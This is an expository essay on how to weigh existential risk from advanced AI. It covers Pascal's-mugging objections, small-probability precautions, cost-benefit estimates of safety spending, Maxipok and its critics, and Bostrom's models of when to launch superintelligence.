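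That answer should not persuade anyone to pay. Handing over the wallet would change the chance of hell by a vanishingly small amount at most, whether that chance was 50% or 5%. The decision should depend on how much an action changes the probability of an outcome. If p(doom) is 10%, a precaution can reduce the risk by at most ten percentage points, and it may not reduce it at all.

Thornley still believes that work on AI safety passes the test. He thinks the outcome is undecided and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. Such closeness is weak evidence, because most people are about as close to the officials who decide every other issue, and being able to reach someone doesn't mean being able to change their mind. But it is enough to make a probability of one in a bajillion look far too low.

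Readers of Thornley's post objected that the usual question is what a society or a government should do, and that a high p(doom) is a good reply to that question. A government may be able to remove a large part of the risk by licensing developers, monitoring chips or signing a treaty, but one person's share of that reduction is much smaller. Suppose the risk is 10% and a set of policies would lower it to 9%. The governments that adopt the policies reduce the risk by 1 in 100. If 10,000 people contributed equally to getting the policies adopted, each person's share would be one in a million, leaving aside the chance that their campaign fails. If each of them ignored chances that small, nobody would contribute and the risk would stay at 10%.

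Small contributions can add up in this way only if each one increases the total a little. Paying Bostrom's mugger a thousand times would not make him a thousand times more likely to deliver what he promises, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't. Some doubts about AI safety work resemble doubts about the mugger. If nobody can make superintelligence safe by any method now in use, 10,000 researchers using those methods will achieve no more than one. Other doubts are about how much each person adds to an effort that works, and they are no reason to abandon it.

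An action meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe can also increase it. Many people who work on AI safety think that some respected projects in their field increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones. The difference an action makes is therefore the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one, which can be negative.

### Small risks that people already guard against

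People take everyday precautions against risks far smaller than most estimates of AI risk. Gregory Lewis (2022) collects examples in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* and suggests that nobody should suspect a Pascal's mugging when the probability is one in a million or more.

Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots for engine failure, and pilots plan for it before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably never need it, but passengers would not accept that as a good reason to skip it. Asteroids are a closer comparison to AI, since one could cause an existential catastrophe. Lewis puts the chance that a "planet killer" hits Earth at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and most people are glad that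 astronomers are watching for one.

Voting is another example. Some early estimates put the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters. With more than ten million voters, that is less than one in a million. But the result affects everyone in the country, so the total expected benefit can still justify voting. Someone who ignored all chances this small would not have this reason to vote in a large election.

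Lewis's most useful example is crossing the road without looking. He assumes about 2,000 serious injuries a year in the United Kingdom, among some 70 million people who each cross one road a day, or about 8 injuries per 100 million crossings. He then guesses that not looking makes an injury 100 times more likely, which raises the risk to about 8 in a million.

Someone who crosses the road once a day for 60 years makes 21,900 crossings. If they never look, their chance of making each crossing without serious injury is 0.999992, so their chance of making all of them safely is 0.999992 raised to the power 21,900, or about 84%. Their lifetime risk of serious injury is about 16%, compared with about 0.2% for someone who always looks.

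Suppose that a pedestrian ignores every probability below one in 100,000. Eight in a million is below that threshold, so looking seems to achieve nothing, and it takes a second or two. The pedestrian doesn't look, makes the same decision every day, and ends up with the 16% risk. If the pedestrian had applied the same threshold once, to the habit of not looking, they would have decided to look every time. The danger is the same in both cases, but the decision depends on whether the pedestrian applies the threshold to each crossing or to the habit.

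AI developers could make the same mistake. If each of 1,000 training runs carried a separate risk of catastrophe just below one in 100,000, a company that ignored risks below that threshold and assessed each run on its own would approve them all. Together, the runs would carry a risk of about 1%. Lewis therefore loosens his own rule, suggesting that a risk is large enough to take seriously if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

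These examples are limited because most of the precautions require little sacrifice. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used seat belts and helmets to argue that acting on very small chances is not fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts and helmets, but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. A seat belt takes a second to fasten, whereas a ban on advanced AI for several decades could deprive people of cures and wealth. So the examples show that very small risks can count, but not how much we should give up to avoid them.

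### Probabilities with little evidence behind them

The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Lewis's essay, argued that the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. If astronomers had good models showing that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept that estimate. He would distrust a made-up number even if it were larger, because it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

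For advocates of a halt, estimating how much it would reduce the risk is a more serious problem than estimating the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are based on neither past cases nor a trusted model. Estimating a policy's effect on that risk requires even more guesses, about what the policy would change and whether it would work. Lewis agrees that weak evidence should lower an estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but he thinks people should then use the corrected estimate like any other probability. If a sceptic cuts a 10% risk by a factor of 100, the result is one in a thousand, still far larger than the risks that airlines and astronomers guard against.

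Another of Lewis's readers proposed testing for a Pascal's mugging by checking whether equally good reasoning supports the opposite action. In the mugger's case it does, because Pascal has no more reason to believe the mugger than to believe that a second stranger will give him even more happy days for keeping his wallet. The reader thought the same would be true of AI safety work if advanced AI were centuries away, because nobody could tell whether today's research would help or harm. With systems that already exist, researchers can observe at least some effects of a precaution, so help and harm need not be equally likely.

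Derek Leben (2020), in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, makes a similar point about building AI at all. He starts with an argument that AI might destroy humanity, that this would be an infinite loss, and that no finite benefit can outweigh a plausible chance of it. Requiring plausibility rules out fears such as a particle accelerator at CERN creating a black hole that destroys the Earth. But Leben thinks it is also plausible that humanity will die out unless it builds superintelligent AI. In his view, the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only AI's ordinary benefits, so we should build it.

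Leben's reply works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, because the expected loss is then infinite whether the probability is 50% or 1%. If the losses are finite, the danger from building AI and the danger from not building it cancel only if they are equally likely and equally bad. Otherwise someone has to estimate and compare them. A pause also differs from never building AI, since it adds only the danger that AI would have averted during the delay.

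### Which probabilities the objection reaches

The table shows how many deaths a precaution would avert on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, if it lowered the probability of human extinction by each amount.

| Difference made | Expected deaths averted | Does the Pascal's mugging objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 800 million | No |
| One in a thousand | 8 million | No |
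| One in a billion | 8 | Only if the number is little more than a guess |
| One in 10³⁰ | Far less than one | Yes |

The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to probabilities of one in ten or one in a thousand. Lewis considers one in a hundred definitely too large for a Pascal's mugging and one in ten billion a reasonable candidate. One in a thousand lies between them, but it is a thousand times his cautious limit of one in a million. Even the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, so a treaty that removed most of that risk would reduce the probability of catastrophe by about one in a thousand. People who accept that figure can still oppose a long ban if they think its drawbacks outweigh the reduction in risk, but they cannot dismiss the risk just because it is improbable.

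A probability of one in a billion is harder to judge. An astronomer with good data on asteroids may be able to defend such a number, and a cheap precaution that saves eight lives on average is worth taking. In the AI debate, a number this small is more likely to describe one person's share of a joint effort, so it is better to ask what the whole effort would achieve. If someone claims without good evidence that a government's entire policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping, that estimate is probably too uncertain to distinguish from a chance of doing harm.

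The objection succeeds when the probability is one in 10³⁰, unless fanaticism is true. The effect on people now alive is practically zero, so the case for acting rests entirely on how many people might live in the future. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger in a pub who uses such reasoning to ask Pascal for a pint. The mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers, because almost any everyday action has some infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. The same reasoning would be behind an argument that even a 10⁻³⁰ reduction in risk justifies halting AI development, or that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a magnificent future justifies continuing it.

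## Whether avoiding existential catastrophe should come before other aims

A risk can be large enough to matter without taking priority over every other aim people have for the future. Some philosophers argue that avoiding existential catastrophe should dominate strategy even if the odds of one are modest. Others make the weaker claim that governments spend far too little on prevention. They can defend this claim by appealing only to the interests of people alive today.

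The simplest reason to put avoiding existential catastrophe first is that such a catastrophe is irreversible. Engineers have made flying safe largely by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Even if everyone survived, people couldn't easily undo an entrenched dictatorship or a loss of control to AI. A country that delays a technology and regrets it can usually build it later. But irreversibility doesn't settle how much to sacrifice, since road deaths are irreversible too and people still drive. A case for strict priority also needs a claim about how much humanity stands to lose.

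### The case from the distant future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tries to estimate that loss. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10¹⁰ people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. Delaying its settlement by one second would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom assumes a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once.

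Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only the years it lasts. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion years, and each year is worth about the same, then a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of its value. Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction loses just as much in expectation. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one in 100 million, though with numbers that small the reasoning begins to resemble Pascal's mugging.

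In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" referred to the loss from humanity spreading into space late. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase for the loss from never doing so, or doing so badly.

Bostrom summarised his conclusion in a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people trying to do good impartially, so it leaves room for duties to family and friends. They have to believe that additional good lives keep adding value and that a life in the distant future counts for about as much as a life today, but they don't have to be utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total well-being that results.

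People with a person-affecting view, who count only the interests of those who exist now, would reject the first of these beliefs. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would mean that six billion people lose an average of about 40 years of life each. He compared this loss with the harm from poverty and disease, and called preventing extinction "a very important but not completely dominating concern". If some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy a much better future, they would also have a reason to want it soon, and would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper.

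Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot use Bostrom's reasoning, because it would justify extreme burdens on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might build underground colonies where residents live permanently and train to rebuild civilisation. It would pay for such projects by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it. One reader replied that people have other reasons to go to great lengths to prevent extinction. On many moral views, it would be especially bad for one generation to end humanity, whether because of the future it destroys or what it owes to the past.

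### The case from people now alive

Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing catastrophe on the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. This analysis relies on the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Agencies estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies commonly use a value of $10 million or more.

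The United States has about 330 million people. A policy that lowered each person's risk of dying by 0.1 percentage point would save 0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million a life, the policy would be worth $3.3 trillion. This estimate excludes people in other countries and any future generations.

Shulman and Thornley choose more cautious inputs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so they give each American a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would then save 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They assume the benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. That exceeds the cost of their proposed programme, which they estimate at less than $400 billion over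 the decade. With inputs they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

They estimate the danger by combining Ord's 10% for AI over the next century with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, for a total of about 17%. From this they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

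The programme has little to do with halting AI. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety research and governance. They argue that a reduction of 0.1 percentage point is a modest assumption, but it is a judgement, open to the same doubts as estimates of the risk. A government could apply the same test to a halt, counting the lost benefits of AI as a cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage point would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a coalition of countries that shared the cost.

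In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same method to AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

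How much of that to spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people choose the share of income s that makes the last dollar spent on safety worth as much to them as a dollar of consumption:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a remaining life at $10 million and divides it by the average American's yearly consumption, which gives a V of about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. So even this weak effect on the risk would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

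His full model usually gives a higher figure. He assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The average across many simulations with different inputs is above 8%, and most of the cases he considers justify spending at least 1%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $280 billion a year, or seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme.

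These results depend on the size of the risk. If it is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%, and if it is below about 0.24% over the decade, the best share is zero with Jones's other inputs unchanged. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is only about 0.05% a decade. For a government that trusted them, Jones's model would justify spending only if there were a more effective way of reducing the risk or the government gave some weight to future generations. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. He also assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks only what to spend on making it safer, so a large safety budget in his model is not an argument for a halt.

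### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high estimate of existential risk can weaken Bostrom's case for putting the avoidance of catastrophe first, because a civilisation that faces great danger in every century probably has no long future to protect.

Suppose that the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% in every century, forever, and that each century humanity survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. If a policy removes a tenth of this century's risk, lowering it from 20% to 18%, the expected value rises to 4.1, a gain of a tenth of a century. Under these assumptions, removing a tenth of this century's risk always gains a tenth of a century, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. Even making this century perfectly safe would gain only one century, which would be very valuable but wouldn't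 justify a delay of 10 million years.

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a short "time of perils" and that the risk will later fall. If it falls to 0.1% a century after this one, a humanity that survives this century can expect to last about 1,000 centuries, counting the present one. The same policy is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 centuries. If the later risk is 1%, the policy is worth only two centuries. The argument therefore requires the risk to fall a long way and stay low, and people who put avoiding catastrophe first have to explain why it would. Some point to space settlement, since few disasters would reach every colony at once, although a hostile AI might. Others expect a safe superintelligence to prevent later disasters. No one has good evidence for either forecast.

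Belief in a time of perils doesn't necessarily favour caution. Jones cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may be best because it gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner. In their account, societies become dangerous before they are rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. That may be a good reason to want growth in general, but it is a weaker reason to speed up AI if AI is the main danger, because developers would reach the danger sooner, after fewer years of safety research.

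Thorstad's objection doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case. That case counts deaths within the next decade, so it doesn't depend on how long civilisation lasts.

### Futures between worthless and best

In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise the priority rule, Maxipok, even on the assumption that the distant future matters most. They think the rule would be justified if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because the only useful thing to do would then be to make the near-best futures more likely. But if many futures lie in between, people can also do a great deal of good by improving a future in which humanity survives anyway.

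In a longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if somebody does act. The change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term the action's existential impact, since it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the second its trajectory impact, since it comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

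In their example, small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If a future without the world government is worth 100 points, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net change is −4 points, but someone following Maxipok would still create the government because it reduces the risk of extinction.

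The world government would be worthwhile if it removed a larger risk. With the same 5% loss, it gains nothing overall by removing a 5% risk of extinction. If it removed a 10% risk, the median that AI researchers gave in the latest AI Impacts survey, the net gain would be 10 − 5 = 5 points. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not that preventing an AI catastrophe is usually not worth the loss. The 5% loss is also invented, and nobody knows how to measure such a loss.

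One argument for the two-group picture is that any decent civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi respond with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to any argument that could change his mind. His world could be anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what he wants.

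Another defence of Maxipok is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that ordinary happiness and freedom for everyone would nearly reach it. But MacAskill and Assadi doubt that badness has a similar limit, since a world with ten times as many people in agony seems much worse. If the worst futures are vastly worse than the best ones are good, even a tiny chance of them could make human survival undesirable on average, which no supporter of Maxipok wants to conclude. One reader thought such futures very unlikely as long as the people in them can choose to die, unless someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat.

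The best use of resources might also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make nearly every other future worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They point out that different groups may divide space between them. If the groups that use resources best end up with 30% of the stars, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is far from both zero and the maximum. The same reader replied that with enough groups the differences would average out, so the total would be hard to influence except by preventing extinction before the division.

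Maxipok could still hold despite all of this if nothing except catastrophes had permanent effects. Wars and dictatorships have always ended so far. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that advanced AI could change that, because an AI system can copy itself exactly, keep backups and enforce a constitution for as long as it runs. They think that some values or institutions becoming permanent this century is at least as likely as extinction. The reader who expected differences between groups to average out was less sure that an AI's values would stay fixed, since new evidence could change how it understands its own goals.

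Some readers accepted much of this and still defended Maxipok. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people could follow. Finding a case where it fails doesn't supply a better rule. The same reader suggested that most ways of permanently spoiling the future would destroy more than 90% of its value, so they would count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already covers.

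Another critic pointed out that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. This objection is especially relevant to a treaty on AI, which rival governments would have to sign without sharing a vision of the future. MacAskill and Assadi could reply that some of their proposals, such as requiring governments to renew major treaties, don't commit anyone to a particular vision.

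### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) had already made a related argument with a simpler model, in which the expected value of the future is the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, and "flourishing" is the value of the future if we avoid one, as a percentage of the best humanity could feasibly achieve.

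In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives is worth 10% as much as the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without reducing the risk, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. The table adds two more of his examples and, in the last row, a case for someone who thinks catastrophe very likely.

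| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the surviving future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points |
| 10% | 50% | 45 points | 5 points |

Flourishing offers a larger gain than survival whenever the chance of surviving is higher than the value of the future if we survive, measured as a fraction of the best possible future. MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for people who think we are very unlikely to survive. It also fails for anyone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous future would be nearly as good as possible. He thinks even a world we would call a utopia could fall far short of the best, so his 10% estimate of the future's value is compatible with a future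 much better than the present. The estimate rests on difficult claims about how good things could become, and someone with common-sense ideas of a good future has little reason to start with such a low estimate.

No one can completely eliminate the risk of catastrophe or guarantee a good future, so we should compare what a year of work or a million dollars would achieve on each problem. MacAskill considers this the weakest part of his case, because people know some ways to reduce the risk of a pandemic but much less about how to make civilisation better in a thousand years. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important, and is not confident that improving the future should come first. One reason to favour improving the future is that fewer people care about it. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few people worry about moral mistakes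 their distant descendants might make.

The product also makes survival necessary, because it is zero if there is no chance of survival, however good the future might have been. MacAskill's own goal is a society that can steer itself towards a very good future, and he expects such a society to have very low existential risk. He adds that his argument concerns only the long-term future and that people have other moral reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as not wanting their loved ones to die.

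MacAskill's argument for aiming at flourishing doesn't necessarily support building AI faster, even if, as a reader of Forethought remarked, the people building it are surely aiming at flourishing already. He doesn't measure flourishing by how soon new technology arrives, and a future in which a few people use AI to seize permanent power would rate poorly by his standard, however rich it was. *Better Futures* lists slowing down an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) as one way to keep options open. MacAskill and Assadi also propose changing when advanced AI arrives, possibly through international limits on compute, to give people more time to think.

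A halt could affect both terms of MacAskill and Assadi's formula. Its existential impact would be positive if developers used the time to make AI safer. Its trajectory impact might be positive if people used the time to decide how to share power over AI, or negative if governments kept the surveillance powers they had acquired to enforce the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would last a few decades, a tiny part of the future that Bostrom describes, so its harm to that future would come mainly from any controls that outlasted it.

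## Accepting a risk of catastrophe for the sake of a large benefit

People who want AI development to continue can grant that the risk of catastrophe is serious and argue that the benefit is worth it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case of this kind. He calculates that people now alive could gain from accepting even a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, because success might let them live far longer. The argument surprised some readers because his earlier work had done so much to make existential risk a top priority.

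Because Bostrom compares expected values, he escapes the charge against the argument from improbability that it pursues one unlikely outcome while disregarding another.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the Russian roulette analogy that critics of the AI companies often use, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, and Bostrom thinks nobody is safe now. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill him at once, or it might give him many more years in better health. He can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

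About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease, reverse ageing and help prevent wars and pandemics. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, that everyone now alive will die anyway if it is never built.

That reply depends on the person-affecting view Bostrom adopts throughout the paper, which leaves future generations out of the calculation. He also leaves out several questions he considers important but hard to handle, such as whether digital minds would have moral status.

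### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes people have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

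Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. A much smaller benefit still justifies a large risk in this model. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is more than three times the latest median estimate among AI researchers. If life after the launch were twice as good, the cut-off would be 67% with 20 extra years and 98.6% with 1,400 years in total.

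However, the model has little bearing on a temporary halt. Even Yudkowsky and Soares hope to see superintelligence eventually, so it is more useful to compare launching now with launching later.

### How long to wait

Delaying the launch of advanced AI may give safety researchers time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but some people will die of other causes in the meantime. A person benefits only if they live until the launch and then survive it. The chance of both is the chance of living that long multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting therefore improves a person's chance of benefiting as long as the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, is greater than yearly mortality.

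Suppose that a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, that this risk falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year, and that yearly mortality is 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average. At first the risk falls by four percentage points a year. Dividing 4% by the 80% chance of success gives 5%, twice the mortality rate, so it is worth waiting. After about three years the risk is near 11% and falling by 2.2 points a year. Dividing 2.2% by the 89% chance of success gives about 2.5%, roughly the mortality rate, so it is time to launch.

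| Time of launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living until then | Chance of reaching the good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| After 3 years | 11% | 93% | 83% |
| After 7 years | 4.9% | 84% | 80% |
| After 10 years | 2.7% | 78% | 76% |
| After 20 years | 0.4% | 61% | 60% |

The best delay improves a person's chances by less than three percentage points, and waiting seven years is about as good as launching at once. So even someone who accepts every assumption in this example would lose little by waiting a few years.

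Bostrom's own formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. In the example, the formula gives 3.1 years, slightly more than the simpler rule gives, because it also counts the years people live before the launch and the small risk of death that remains afterwards.

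*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of how long to wait before launch. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year, 2.6 years if it falls by 50% and 1.3 years if it falls by 90%. Waits are longest at middling rates of progress because slow progress adds too little safety to justify a long wait, while fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch. Even with a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, but 2.5% of people would die during that year.

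But a 2.5% mortality rate is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the roughly eight billion people alive. His model correctly gives people an average of 40 remaining years but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the best wait in the example rises from three years to more than eight, and the risk at launch falls below 4%. Bostrom's other waiting times are probably too short for the same reason.

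The rule also gives a rough test of proposals for a halt. A six-month pause starting from a 20% risk benefits people now alive if it lowers that risk by more than one percentage point, or by about a third of a point at the lower mortality rate. In Bostrom's model, 53% of people now alive would die during a thirty-year ban, so even a ban that made superintelligence perfectly safe would improve their chances of survival only if launching today carried a risk above 53%. At today's annual number of deaths, about 1.9 billion people would die during the ban, which lowers that threshold to about a quarter. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk higher than either figure, so their ban could pass Bostrom's test if they are right about the danger and the ban works. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to justify so long a ban on grounds other than the lifespans of existing people.

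### Discounting, better lives and caution

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Discounting future years at 3% a year makes a 1,400-year life worth about 33 years today, and a 40-year life worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. An impatient person mostly wants to avoid dying soon, so the 1,400-year figure matters much less to them.

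Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, which favours launching sooner. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also favours speed, because impatient people don't want to wait for better lives. He next allows for caution by giving each additional year of good life somewhat less value than the one before, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table shows the best wait in four cases as he adds these assumptions one at a time.

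| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| Adding a 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
| Adding caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

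With all three additions, people facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would launch when it reached about 21%. If the risk began at 80% and fell by 1% a year, they would launch at 58%. These are still extraordinary gambles, partly because Bostrom assumes only mild caution. He bases the degree of caution on studies of how people value longer lives in health decisions, which did not cover human extinction. Someone that cautious would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death to double the total value of their remaining life, but would accept a 40% chance. Many people would probably refuse that too.

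### Fast development and a late pause

So far the risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will go faster once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet put it to general use. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. He expects the easiest problems to run out after a year or so.

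In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system already exists. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so these lengths depend heavily on a schedule that Bostrom made up for illustration. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, so if it started at 50%, people would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

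In another scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk falls by only 5% a year. If developers could build it at once, people facing a 20% risk should build it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years earlier than normal. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

His advice is sound only if safety research speeds up late in development and developers can stop when they reach that stage. If researchers need ten years to understand how these systems work before they can test one properly, hurrying through the early stage takes away the time they need most. A developer with a finished system will also be under strong pressure to use it.

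Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four tests out of five. Even weak tests help, because people can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In the first scenario, if nobody knows the starting risk, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In a scenario where research speeds up in the later years, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly increase the risk. If people fix the date of a launch or the end of a halt in advance, they give up the chance to respond to evidence.

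### Who gains from speed

The best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. In the earlier example, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want it immediately, while someone with a 0.5% chance should prefer to wait more than ten years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain.

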